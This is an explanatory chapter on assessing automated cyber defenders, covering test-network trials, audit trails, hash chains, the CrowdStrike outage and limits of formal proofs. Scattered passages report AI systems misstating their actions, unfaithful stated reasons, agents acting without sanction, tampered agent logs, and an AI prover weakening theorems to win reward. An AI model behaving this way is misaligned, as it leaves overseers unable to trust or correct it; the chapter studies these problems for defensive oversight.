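A test network runs real software on virtual machines, so actions take as long and fail in the same ways as they would on a network in ordinary use. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender directly on such a network. The network had eight hosts, including two public web servers, a database and three workstations, with real security flaws for the attacker to exploit. Scripted users browsed websites, transferred files and queried the database. Du and Kiekintveld call this an "operational network" but make clear that it had no real users or attackers.

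Every five seconds, the defender received alerts and could isolate or reboot a host, increase its logging, deploy a decoy or do nothing. It lost points when the attacker made progress and when its own actions disrupted users. An episode lasted about eight minutes, which made experience slow to collect, so FOE-Dreamer learns a model of how the network behaves and does most of its practice inside that model. Training took three days on eight copies of the network.

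Du and Kiekintveld used two scripted attackers. The cautious one leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, while the opportunistic one carries on if the target seems valuable enough. The table gives the average scores. Rainbow and IQN are standard learning methods that were trained for the same time, and the rule-based defender sets decoys and isolates hosts that raise serious alerts.

| Defender | Cautious attacker | Opportunistic attacker |
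|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
| Rule-based | −138 | −88 |
| Random actions | −152 | −242 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow, but it also had more information during training. The test network recorded the attacker's true actions, and FOE-Dreamer used these records to learn to predict the attacker's next move. A company under attack would not have such records. When Du and Kiekintveld removed the prediction component and one other feature, its scores fell to −78 and −58. These are still better than Rainbow's, so the extra information explains at most part of the advantage.

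The results also apply only to these two attackers, which FOE-Dreamer faced in both training and testing. Du and Kiekintveld did not test it against unfamiliar attackers or ones that adapt to the defender, so it has not yet faced a search like Trident's. Even against these two, it sometimes used up its decoys early, or repeatedly isolated and rebooted a host while it could not tell which attacker it faced.

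Trials on such a network are much slower than simulation. Each episode takes about eight minutes, and resetting the machines takes up to 90 seconds more. An operator using all eight copies could run 300 trials in about six hours. The 30,000 trials needed for a bound of 0.01 per cent would take more than three weeks, and the operator would have to start again after changing the defender.

### From trials to real networks

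A defender that does well in a simulator may do worse elsewhere, because simulators leave out details that affect its decisions. Du and Kiekintveld's examples are slow logins, actions that only partly succeed, services that depend on one another, and the timing of ordinary work. On their own network, isolating a host took less than a second, but rebooting one took two to six seconds, depending on how busy it was. FOE-Dreamer learned to prefer isolation when the two were otherwise equally useful. It would have had no reason to learn this in a simulator that gave both actions the same duration.

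Few studies have measured how much performance policies lose when they move from a simulator to a test network. Du and Kiekintveld cite the original report on CybORG, in which policies trained in the simulator succeeded only 66 per cent of the time on a network of virtual machines, even though engineers had built it to match the simulator. According to Shaikh and colleagues, the early CybORG experiments were simplified capture-the-flag exercises on small networks, so the figure may not apply to a CAGE 4 defender.

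Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which led the country's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme, released a simulator called Yawning Titan in 2022. Du and Kiekintveld list it with CybORG as a simulator whose policies still have to be transferred beyond the simulator. The release lets other researchers run their own trials, but it does not show how the programme's defenders would perform on a military network.

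The remaining step is to move from a test network to one with real users and attackers. Rice and colleagues say they know of no defender in production whose response policy was learned by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind KEEP, and the surveys they cite describe such defenders as still at the research stage. Du and Kiekintveld also leave the move to production for future work. Shaikh and colleagues say that companies are increasingly adopting SOAR platforms that use AI to respond to incidents on their own. That description could fit a platform on which AI recognises the attack and a fixed playbook responds, so it does not contradict Rice and colleagues. A company might also be using a learned defender without having said so publicly. But an operator considering one today has no published record of its performance in real incidents.

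## Audit trails and reports of failures in operation

An operator who deploys an automated defender can gather evidence that no simulator provides, as long as the defender's actions leave a usable record. An *audit trail* is a record of a system's inputs, decisions and actions, kept so that others can check it later.

### What to record about each response

Suppose the operator has now listed the warehouse's label printers that depend on 10.0.2.77, the machine from the firewall example. One night the defender requests that the machine be isolated. A checker rejects the request and blocks only the machine's internet traffic. A useful record of this response would contain seven items.

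| Item | Example | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Full text of the alert: contact with a known-threat address at 02:13 | Whether the defender reacted to a genuine signal |
| Software and policy version | Defender 4.2, rules of 3 March | Whether the version now running has the same fault |
| Action proposed | Isolate 10.0.2.77 | What the defender would have done without the checker |
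| Rule applied | Rule 12: isolating warehouse machines needs approval; otherwise block internet traffic | Why the checker changed the action |
| Approval | Request to the duty analyst at 02:14; no reply | Whether a person agreed to this exact action |
| Action executed | Internet traffic from 10.0.2.77 blocked at 02:16 | What changed on the network |
| Outcome | Printers kept working; examination next day found no infection | Whether the action was needed, and what it cost |

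Common minimum lists of what a log must record include less about the reasons for an action. Tarleton State University's *AU-3*, which follows a control from the American standards institute NIST, requires the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of everyone and everything involved. A log could meet that requirement without naming the rule or policy version behind the action. Kasselman (2026) and five co-authors go further in a draft internet standard for AI agents, with a list that includes the action requested, the authorisation decision, any risk assessment that influenced it, and a correlation identifier, a number shared by all the entries about one request. But Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that this list omits the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. In cyber defence, the equivalent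 would be an entry that reads "isolate host" without the host's address.

Audit trail entries also have to preserve the order of events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps more than from any single step. For example, an automated defender might disconnect servers one by one until nobody can work.

### Why proposals and executed actions need separate entries

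Suppose a defender proposes to isolate the payroll server every night, and its checker refuses every time. A log of executed actions would not show these proposals. If an operator relaxed the checker's rules because the log looked clean, the defender would isolate the server the next night. A log of proposals alone would overstate what the defender did, because some orders never take effect. For example, the CAGE 4 simulator discarded orders while a defender was busy.

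Proposed actions also go missing from the logs of widely used software. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied *harnesses*, the programs that carry out a language model's tool calls and log its work. One harness, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the logs looked complete but lacked calls that the model had made, for this or a similar reason.

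Approval needs its own entry because the software may carry out a different action from the one a person approved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists this mismatch among the problems that a record of an agent's work should expose. An analyst might approve isolating 10.0.2.77 while the order that reaches the network names 10.0.2.15, the payroll service. The approval therefore has to include the exact address. It also has to come from a system that the agent doesn't control. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval. Under Kasselman's draft, such a confirmation does not count as authorisation by itself.

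Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes two signed records, one tied to the request as authorised and the other to the request as sent. Comparing them would reveal a change of address between authorisation and sending. The firewall might still reject the request or fail partway through carrying it out, so the firewall should supply the audit entry for the executed action.

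### Hash chains

An intruder who gains access to the log will want to edit it, and so might an employee who wants to hide a mistake. A *hash function* makes such edits detectable. It turns any text into a fixed-length number called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

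*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that adds each entry as follows:

1. The program gives the entry the next sequence number.
2. It looks up the hash of the previous entry.
3. It calculates a new hash from the previous hash, the sequence number and the content of the entry.
4. It stores all of these together.

If *eₙ* is the content of entry *n* and *H* is the hash function, the hash of the entry is

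*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ*₋₁, *n*, *eₙ*).

Suppose a log has three entries, and somebody changes the first from "isolated the payroll server" to "isolated a laptop". The stored *h*₁ no longer matches the entry. If the forger replaces *h*₁ with the correct hash of the new text, *h*₂ no longer matches, because the program calculated it from the old *h*₁. The forger can recalculate *h*₂ and *h*₃ too. The log is then consistent again, but its last hash has changed, so anyone who kept a copy of the old *h*₃ can detect the forgery by comparing the two.

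The protection therefore depends on a trusted copy of the latest hash, stored where neither the forger nor the defender can alter it. The copy covers only entries logged before it was made. If the operator saves a copy every hour on the hour, an intruder who takes over the logging machine at 02:50 can rewrite everything since 02:00 without detection.

Whoever runs the log could also keep two internally consistent versions and show one to the insurer and the other to the regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a known defence, in which several independent witnesses must sign each saved hash before anyone accepts it.

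### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry against the end of a long hash chain is slow because the checker has to recalculate the hash of every later entry. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, that is about half a million hashes on average. A *Merkle tree* reduces this to 20 steps.

The program first hashes every entry. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the *root*, is left. With four entries,

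*h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄), root = *H*(*h*₁₂, *h*₃₄).

To show that the third entry belongs to the log, the operator provides the entry, *h*₄ and *h*₁₂. The checker hashes the entry to get *h*₃, combines *h*₃ with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄, combines *h*₁₂ with *h*₃₄ to get the root, and compares the root with a trusted copy. A proof for a log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

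Short proofs are useful when the checker should see only part of the log. A supplier whose address the defender blocked could verify the entry about the block without receiving entries about other people. A similar proof shows that today's log extends yesterday's without changing it. *Right to History* (2026) cites an earlier design whose proofs took 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events.

### What an intact log leaves open

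Both structures show that nobody has changed or reordered the entries since the program recorded them and somebody saved the hash. They do not show whether the log is complete, the alerts in it were true or the decisions were sound.

Dai and colleagues showed that a hash chain can fail to detect false records made by the program that writes the log. They added a hash chain to a harness, then made the harness omit a reply by the model from its log in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the hashes from whatever it had written.

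Zhao gives a general argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a defender's log lists 40 isolations, each with an approval, and the operator claims that a person approved every isolation. The log would be identical if the defender had also carried out a 41st isolation without approval and omitted it. The log alone therefore cannot confirm the claim, however good its hashes and signatures are. Confirming it requires a record that the defender does not write and that would have contained the 41st isolation.

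Refuting the claim that every isolation was approved takes less evidence than confirming it. One isolation in the firewall's log with no matching approval is enough, provided the approval log is complete for that period. If the approvals for that hour are lost, Zhao would call the case undecidable, since the missing approval may have existed.

Dai and colleagues tested a second record of this kind. A separate program logged the traffic between harness and model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. The researchers then compared this record with the harness's own log to find events that the harness had omitted and false events that it had added. This exposed all 28 false logs. In a further test with comparison rules fixed in advance, the method found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for added events raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

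Careful reading did not reliably reveal altered logs in a test on 115 pairs of logs. One language model flagged 49 per cent of the altered logs and 5 per cent of the unaltered ones. Another flagged 85 per cent of the altered logs, but also 42 per cent of the unaltered ones. Human readers, judged by the majority of three, flagged 37 per cent of the altered logs and 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. The logs came from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the percentages may differ for a defender's logs, but anyone reading a single log has the same difficulty because they have nothing to compare it with.

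The firewall and the software that isolates machines can keep their own logs of the orders they receive from a network defender. *HANSARD* (2026) adds that each independent recorder should number its entries, so that deleting one leaves a visible gap. Numbering works only for monitored channels. If the defender also has an unlogged maintenance connection to a router, orders sent that way leave no gap in the numbering.

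A log can record a false input without showing that it is false. Dai and colleagues altered the output of a failing test so that it appeared to have passed, before either the model or the log of model traffic received it, so the log contained the same false line. Only a separate process log, which recorded the test program's exit code, exposed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. An attacker's forged alert would enter a defender's log in the same way, and exposing it would require evidence from another source, such as a recording of the network traffic.

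### A language model's stated reasons

A language-model defender can write an explanation into the log, such as "I isolated 10.0.2.77 because it contacted a known-threat address". An investigator can check the firewall's log for the isolation and the connection log for the contact, but neither log shows whether the contact was the defender's reason for isolating the machine.

A second record doesn't help with that part either. When Dai and colleagues gave the model readers an independent record, most of what the readers cited from it was the agent's own words. The record established that the agent had produced those words, but not that they were true. The readers also overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations that rested on something other than the agent's statements.

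An explanation may leave out what actually influenced the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that agents given documents and tools may still rely on what the model learned in training, often without making this clear in their output. It adds that some AI systems have given false information about their actions or intentions. The guide does not measure how often either happens. An explanation's plausibility does not show that it is accurate, since the justifications for the planted errors in Bono's trial were also plausible.

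The operator can test an explanation by running the incident again with one fact changed. Suppose the model isolates the machine in 18 of 20 repetitions with the original alert, and in 17 of 20 when the known-threat address is replaced with a harmless one. The address then had little effect on the decision, even if the explanation gave it as the reason. If the second figure were 2 of 20, the explanation would be much more credible. Repetition is necessary because, according to the guide, an agent may act differently on identical prompts.

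This test shows how the model tends to behave in such a situation, which may differ from what happened on the night in question. It requires the complete input and the same version of the model, which is another reason to record both. Without the test, a stated reason is a useful lead for an investigator but weak evidence that the decision was sound.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, an update to the security company CrowdStrike's Falcon software crashed Windows computers around the world, more than eight million of them according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Neither an attack nor a misjudged alert caused the crashes.

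CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the cause. Falcon's sensor, the part that runs on customers' machines, looks for suspicious behaviour by comparing events with patterns. The company can send new patterns as data files, without changing the sensor's code. In February 2024 it introduced a type of pattern for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

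For months the mismatch had no effect, because the 21st field of every pattern held a *wildcard*, which accepts any value. One of the new patterns in the July update required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of its list and hit invalid memory. Part of the sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole computer.

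CrowdStrike's automatic checker, the Content Validator, passed the file because the file matched the definition, which called for 21 fields. The tests missed the fault because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the last field, as did the pattern CrowdStrike used for a stress test and the patterns in the earlier updates that had worked.

The validator's approval was therefore weaker evidence than it appeared, because the validator relied on the same mistaken definition as the people who wrote the pattern and so could not expose the mistake. The earlier successes were also irrelevant to this fault, because none had used the 21st field. Loading the new file into a real sensor on one test machine would probably have revealed the problem, and CrowdStrike now tests every new pattern this way. It also added a check that stops the sensor from reading beyond the end of the list, even if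 the definition is wrong.

CrowdStrike had not released the update in stages, and it lists this among its findings. A small first stage can catch faults that affect only a small share of machines. If a fault crashes 3 machines in 1,000, a first group of 1,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one crash, by the same calculation as for trials without a failure. A fault that crashed most machines would show up in a much smaller group. But if the first group runs the update for four hours, everyone else is without protection against the new attack during that time. In terms of the rule for acting without approval, the delay increases the damage from attacks in the meantime but greatly reduces the harm that a faulty update can do. CrowdStrike now releases patterns to successively larger groups and lets customers choose when to receive them.

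The company wrote this account of its own failure, so it may present itself too favourably in places. But the account includes a memory dump from a crashed machine, which shows the list of 20 valid entries followed by an invalid 21st. An operator can use such detail to look for the same conditions in other products, which makes the account more useful to them than a count of attacks blocked.

### Why incident reports do not give a failure rate

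A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of actions, and incident reports provide, at best, the number of failures. Twelve reports of wrongly isolated servers would mean a rate of 1.2 per cent if the defender had isolated 1,000 servers, and 0.0012 per cent if it had isolated a million.

The same gap makes it hard to compare products. Suppose one defender has 12 reported failures in 100,000 isolations and another has 3 in 2,000. The second has fewer reports, but its reported failure rate is 0.15 per cent, more than 12 times the first one's 0.012 per cent.

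Reports of failures can easily leave out the total number of runs. A recent CIR Magazine article, *NCSC*, about the British cyber security centre's advice on AI agents, mentions a government-backed assessment that found 19 cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned or unintended actions involving real people or organisations. The article does not make clear how many runs there were altogether, so the failure rate could be 100% if there were only those ten, or one in a thousand if there were 10,000.

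Not every failure leads to a report. A bank whose website goes down may have to explain the failure publicly, while a team that loses the use of a laptop for an afternoon probably won't tell anyone. If only one failure in ten leads to a report, the true rate is ten times the reported one. Failures may also share a cause. The CrowdStrike outage can be counted as one faulty update or as more than eight million crashed computers. An operator therefore needs separate figures for how often an update fails and how many machines a single failure can affect.

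An operator's audit trail can supply the missing total, because it includes the actions that caused no trouble. It can also provide an estimate of *q*, the probability that an alert is true, if the team investigates alerts afterwards and records the outcomes. Suppose the defender isolated 200 machines last year. The team confirmed an intrusion on 120 and ruled one out on 30, but wiped the other 50 before anyone examined them. The share of justified isolations is then between 60 per cent (if all 50 were clean) and 85 per cent (if none were).

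That range may be too wide to settle the decision. If a needless isolation does twice as much harm as a justified one prevents, acting without approval is worthwhile only when *q* is above 67 per cent. The team would have to start examining machines before wiping them. Attacks that the defender never detected would still be missing from the calculation, because it took no action against them and so the audit trail has no entry to count.

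## What a valid proof leaves unproved

A proof can rule out a fault that has never caused trouble and so doesn't appear in records of past failures. But every formal guarantee has the form "if the assumptions hold, then the modelled system meets the specification".

A valid proof alone does not tell an operator whether an automated defender will leave the company able to work. The specification must also express what the company needs, and the model must match the deployed system. The proof also depends on a sound *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for the proof to apply to the running system, including compilers, hardware and the proof tool. Attackers must stay within the proof's assumptions, and all these conditions must still hold after later changes.

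Suppose engineers have proved that a defender never stops staff machines from reaching the payroll service at 10.0.2.15 on port 443. The table lists five ways staff could still lose access.

| Gap | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wrong specification | Staff machines look up the payroll service's address on a name server. The defender blocks the name server, which the specification does not mention. |
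| Wrong model | The firewall can hold only 1,000 rules and deletes the oldest when it is full. The model has no such limit, and the deleted rule was the one that allowed payroll traffic. |
| Fault in the trusted base | The solver crashes while checking a proposed block, and the script that runs it records a pass. |
| Attacker outside the assumptions | An intruder with the administrator's password edits the firewall directly. |
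| Change after the proof | The IT department moves the payroll service to 10.0.2.16, which the proof does not cover. |

### Bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for such gaps in working software. A distributed system is a group of computers that must act as one. Two of the three systems studied, IronFleet and Verdi, run copies of a service on several machines and make them agree on the order of requests. The third, Chapar, stores data on several machines and ensures that nobody sees a reply before the message it answers. A company running several copies of its defender would need similar software to share the token from the login-server example.

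The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation. They also ran the systems with a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned errors from the operating system. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they checked the others for it. They found 16 bugs. The developers confirmed every problem, although IronFleet's developers did not consider one of them a bug.

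| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | After a restart, a server that failed to open its saved data assumed there was none, and answered as if earlier requests had never happened |
| Specification | 2 | A version of the program that could carry out the same request twice still passed verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A crash of the proof tool counted as a pass |

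None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules by which the machines coordinate, although the researchers searched specifically for protocol bugs during a study of more than eight months. By contrast, one year of bug reports for four mature unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system. The unverified systems are larger and have far more users, so the counts are not directly comparable. But protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to implement, so the result is good evidence that verification worked where the developers applied it.

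The bugs were concentrated at the boundary, in components that were typically only a few hundred lines long. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code generated from a verified program. A function that lists the updates a slow machine has missed ran out of memory when the machine was more than 500,000 requests behind. The developers had proved what the function calculates but not how much memory it uses.

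The bugs in the verification tools are more worrying, because they can undermine any proof. IronFleet's build program read only the verifier's first message, so it missed a later one reporting that the proof tool had crashed. The proof tool did crash, because IronFleet's developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. With both faults present, even a program that asserted something false would pass. Fonseca and colleagues recommend giving a verifier false statements to check that it rejects them, and designing it to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. Their tests for the boundary detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

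A verified compiler makes the trusted base smaller, because engineers no longer have to assume that an ordinary compiler translates their program correctly. The verified compiler still needs testing. Fonseca and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. Engineers also have to trust the hardware and the tool that checked the compiler's proof.

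Fonseca and colleagues attribute the good record of the verified parts to redundancy. A bug gets through only if the code is wrong and the specification or verifier has a matching fault. This works best when the code and the check on it are independent, unlike CrowdStrike's validator and the faulty file it passed.

### Testing a specification

The bug that IronFleet's developers disputed concerned repeated requests. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and IronFleet's program recognises the second copy and ignores it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification because the specification never required the protection. The developers replied that they already knew this and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include ignoring duplicates. If an automated defender's specification had the same omission,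 an order to restore a machine that arrived twice could be carried out twice, and the second restoration would discard whatever staff had done since the first.

The bug in Chapar's specification made a check meaningless because no program could fail it. Part of a test program established that a post existed and then checked for the post again, when it should have checked for the photo that belonged with the post. The equivalent for an automated defender would be "if the alert is severe, confirm that the alert is severe".

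Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect, because in logic "if *X*, then *Y*" is true whenever *X* is impossible. Suppose one engineer assumes that every isolation takes effect immediately, and another assumes that it takes at least a second. No system satisfies both assumptions, so a proof tool could derive from them that the payroll service never goes down, and also that it is always down. Engineers can guard against this by using a solver to look for an example that meets all the assumptions, since the proof is worthless if none exists.

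Engineers can also break the program to see whether verification fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with a tool that disables randomly chosen pieces of code. The tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the part of IronFleet it altered, to find a change that removed the protection against repeats and still passed verification. Engineers could do the same to a defender by removing the condition that spares login servers. If the proof still succeeded, the specification would not require the defender to spare them.

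Another way to test a specification is to prove consequences of it and see whether they look reasonable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter, and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value. Anyone who expected each operation to add one would notice the problem. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification should write such tests.

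Deliberately breaking the program reveals only requirements that the program meets but the specification omits. It would not reveal the missing name server in the payroll example, because neither the defender nor its specification accounts for it. Finding that requirement takes someone who knows how staff reach the service, or a trial in which staff try to use it.

### Why "malicious" resists specification

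"The payroll service stays reachable" is fairly easy to specify, because engineers can express it as a condition on packets and firewall rules. Two people checking the same rules would agree on whether the condition holds. They might disagree about whether it is sufficient, as with the name server, but they could add the missing service as another condition on packets and firewall rules.

Whether a defender blocks only malicious activity can depend on facts missing from the data it receives. Suppose a server copies the customer database to an outside address at two in the morning. This could be a new backup arrangement or a theft by someone with a stolen password. If the packets and logs are identical in both cases, any rule that relies on them must treat both the same way, so it will either block the backup or allow the theft. A better proof would not help, because the packets and logs don't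 show whether the company authorised the copy.

Engineers can replace the vague requirement with a precise one that a defender can enforce and a solver can check, such as "the database server never sends data to an address outside the approved list". But a thief could comply with this rule by sending stolen data to space rented from an approved storage provider, and the company's new backup service would violate it until somebody updated the list.

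Instead of writing a definition, designers often train a detector on examples that analysts have labelled. The labels then serve as the specification, including any mistakes, and the analysts in Bono's trial made many. A proof that a detector always reproduces such labels would also prove that it reproduces the mistakes.

"Acceptable disruption" is also hard to specify because the harm an outage does depends on when it happens. An hour without the payroll service may be a minor nuisance on the third of the month and a serious problem on payday. Rules written for people can leave such judgements open. Britain's Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in", and learners find out what this means through instruction and practice. A model checker can only test a limit on disruption if someone has expressed that limit as a number.

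A company can set a limit on outages, for example by allowing at most ten minutes of payroll outage a day and none on payday. Engineers could then try to prove that the defender respects the limit, provided they know how long each of its actions takes. The proof would not show that ten minutes is the right figure. Requirements can also conflict. If the payroll server itself is infected, no defender can both isolate every infected machine within a minute and keep the payroll service running. A solver can detect the conflict, but somebody in the company has to decide which requirement to relax.

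This is why proofs help more with *C*, the cost of a needless action, than with *q*, the probability that an alert is true.

### A Wi-Fi attack that contradicted no proof

When a phone or laptop joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this four-way handshake was secure, and others proved the same of the main encryption method used with it. The handshake had been in use for 14 years with no known weakness when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens discovered the KRACK attack in 2017. Their paper, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, reports that every Wi-Fi device they examined was vulnerable to some version of it.

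A device installs the new key when it receives the third message and starts a counter that goes up with every packet it sends. The encryption is secure only if the device never uses the same counter value twice with the same key. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point resends the third message if it receives no reply. An attacker between the two can hold back the reply, so that the device receives the third message again, reinstalls the same key and resets the counter.

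The key and counter together determine a stream of bits, *s*, which the device combines with each message. Let ⊕ mean comparing two strings bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. If two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ use the same stream, the attacker sees *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *s* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *s*. Combining them cancels the stream:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂.

An attacker who can guess one of the messages can therefore work out the other without learning the key.

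Vanhoef explains that the attack does not violate the proofs about the handshake. They establish that the key stays secret and that the device and access point are who they claim to be, and both remained true during the attack. But the proofs did not model when a device should install the key, so they did not rule out installing it twice. The encryption had also been proved secure, but only if the counter never repeated, and nobody had proved that the handshake preserved that condition.

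Following the standard closely made some devices more vulnerable. Windows and iOS resisted the attack on the four-way handshake because, contrary to the standard, they ignored repeats of its third message, although a related attack still worked on them. A device proved to follow the standard exactly would have accepted the repeated messages that the attack relied on.

The first fixes were also incomplete. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) describe further ways to make devices reinstall keys, including one that combines handshake messages with sleep-mode messages. They conclude that formally modelling the Wi-Fi standard would help secure it. Researchers later built a formal model that includes the handshakes, the sleep mode and the counters. The model reproduces the attacks when it omits the countermeasures, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures keep the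 keys secret.

An automated defender assembled from verified parts could have the same weakness. A proof about seL4 might show that a captured log reader can't read the firewall password, and a proof about a shield might show that every order it approves is safe. Neither shows that only the shield can send orders. Engineers can look for such gaps by listing each proof's assumptions and noting the proof, test or procedure that supports each one.

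### Stronger attackers and later changes

Any security proof assumes limits on what the attacker can do. Engineers can loosen those limits and try the proof again, as the researchers did when they let the attacker in their Wi-Fi model exploit repeated counters. If every other assumption stays the same, a proof against the stronger attacker also covers the weaker one. But some limits have to remain, because an attacker who can do enough will always win. Someone who can cut the electricity to the payroll server will take it offline whatever the defender does. The proof therefore has to assume that attackers can't reach the power supply, and the company has to support that assumption with a locked door.

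A runtime monitor can check some of the remaining assumptions. In the payroll example, a monitor could compare the firewall's log with the defender's orders and report any edit the defender did not order. This would expose the intruder with the administrator's password, though only after the first edit. Other assumptions cannot be monitored this way. The safety games described earlier assume that the defender sees every compromise, and a missed compromise produces no signal.

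Proofs also need updating when the software changes. Wilcox, Anton and colleagues learned this from verifying Verdi's coordination protocol, and in *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* they call repeating the verification inevitable.

A proof covers only the exact software and rules it was written for, so updates cause more trouble when the proof takes longer to redo. A solver can check a small firewall change quickly enough for the operator to repeat the check every time, but a proof written by hand may need weeks of repair. If a vendor updates its defender every month and the proof takes two weeks to repair, an operator who installs each update immediately will run unverified software about half the time. An operator who waits for the proof will spend those two weeks exposed to any flaws the update fixes. The operator can store a hash of the software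 and rules that the proof covers, and have the defender's start-up program raise an alarm when the hash no longer matches.

The defender's own actions also change the network. Each new block alters the firewall that the engineers analysed, so a proof about a single configuration no longer applies after the first block. A safety game, by contrast, covers every position that play can reach. Marzari and colleagues add that a learned policy shapes the situations it later encounters. After a defender has isolated ten machines, the remaining traffic may be unlike any recorded before, and a proof limited to the recorded range would not cover it.

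### Proofs written by AI systems

The work of writing and repairing proofs has been one of the main objections to formal methods, and AI systems are beginning to reduce it. In 2026, researchers verified the teaching kernel xv6 with the help of AI agents, covering about 65 lines of code a day. At that rate, Wireshark's 4.9 million lines would take more than 200 years. The comparison is only a rough guide, because agents can work in parallel and newer ones may be faster, but a large program may also be harder to verify per line. It suggests that verification is becoming practical for a small component, such as the checker that approves a defender's actions, well before it is practical for all the software a company runs.

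Operators do not have to trust the AI system that wrote a machine-checked proof. A separate program checks every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong, however plausible it looks. Tests offer much weaker protection. In the AI Cyber Challenge, wrong patches passed them.

A proof checker establishes only that the proof supports the theorem as written. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs might add an assumption or weaken the theorem to make the proof easier, and the checker would still accept it. People should therefore settle the theorem and its assumptions before the system starts, and confirm afterwards that neither has changed.

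Dickson anticipated this split in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He accepts that there is good evidence that AI helps with proving theorems, but sees much less evidence that it helps with modelling and specification, where he locates many of the greatest difficulties. The xv6 result supports the first claim but does little to challenge the second, since the proof covers only one precise theorem.

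AI systems could still help people write specifications. A system that read the network's traffic logs might notice that staff machines contact the name server before they reach the payroll service, and propose adding the name server to the list. But the logs would not show that the auditors will need a server next month that nobody has used since last year. They would also contain traffic that nobody needs, so someone who knows the business would have to review the proposals.

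### Guarantees about an open world

Dickson mainly criticises a more ambitious use of proof, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, using a *world model* that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They argue that tests alone are not enough, because conditions change after deployment and adversaries may find failures that testers missed.

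Dickson replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that software bugs would not make the lander fail. The guarantee did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis attributing about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

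He also reads supporters of guaranteed safe AI as promising failure rates of zero. Their definition is broader than that. Besides a proof that covers every input, it accepts an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. This answers the charge of promising perfection, but the limit still depends on the world model. Let *ε* be the highest probability of failure if the model is right, and *δ* the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Then the overall probability of failure is at most

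*ε* + *δ*.

Suppose a model implies that a defender has at most a one-in-a-million chance of cutting off the payroll service this year, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits an important connection. The operator can then claim only that the chance of a cut-off is at most about 1 per cent, and making *ε* smaller would hardly change that. Dalrymple and colleagues account for some of this uncertainty by allowing several world models, each with its own probability, but a connection that nobody thought of would be missing from all of them.

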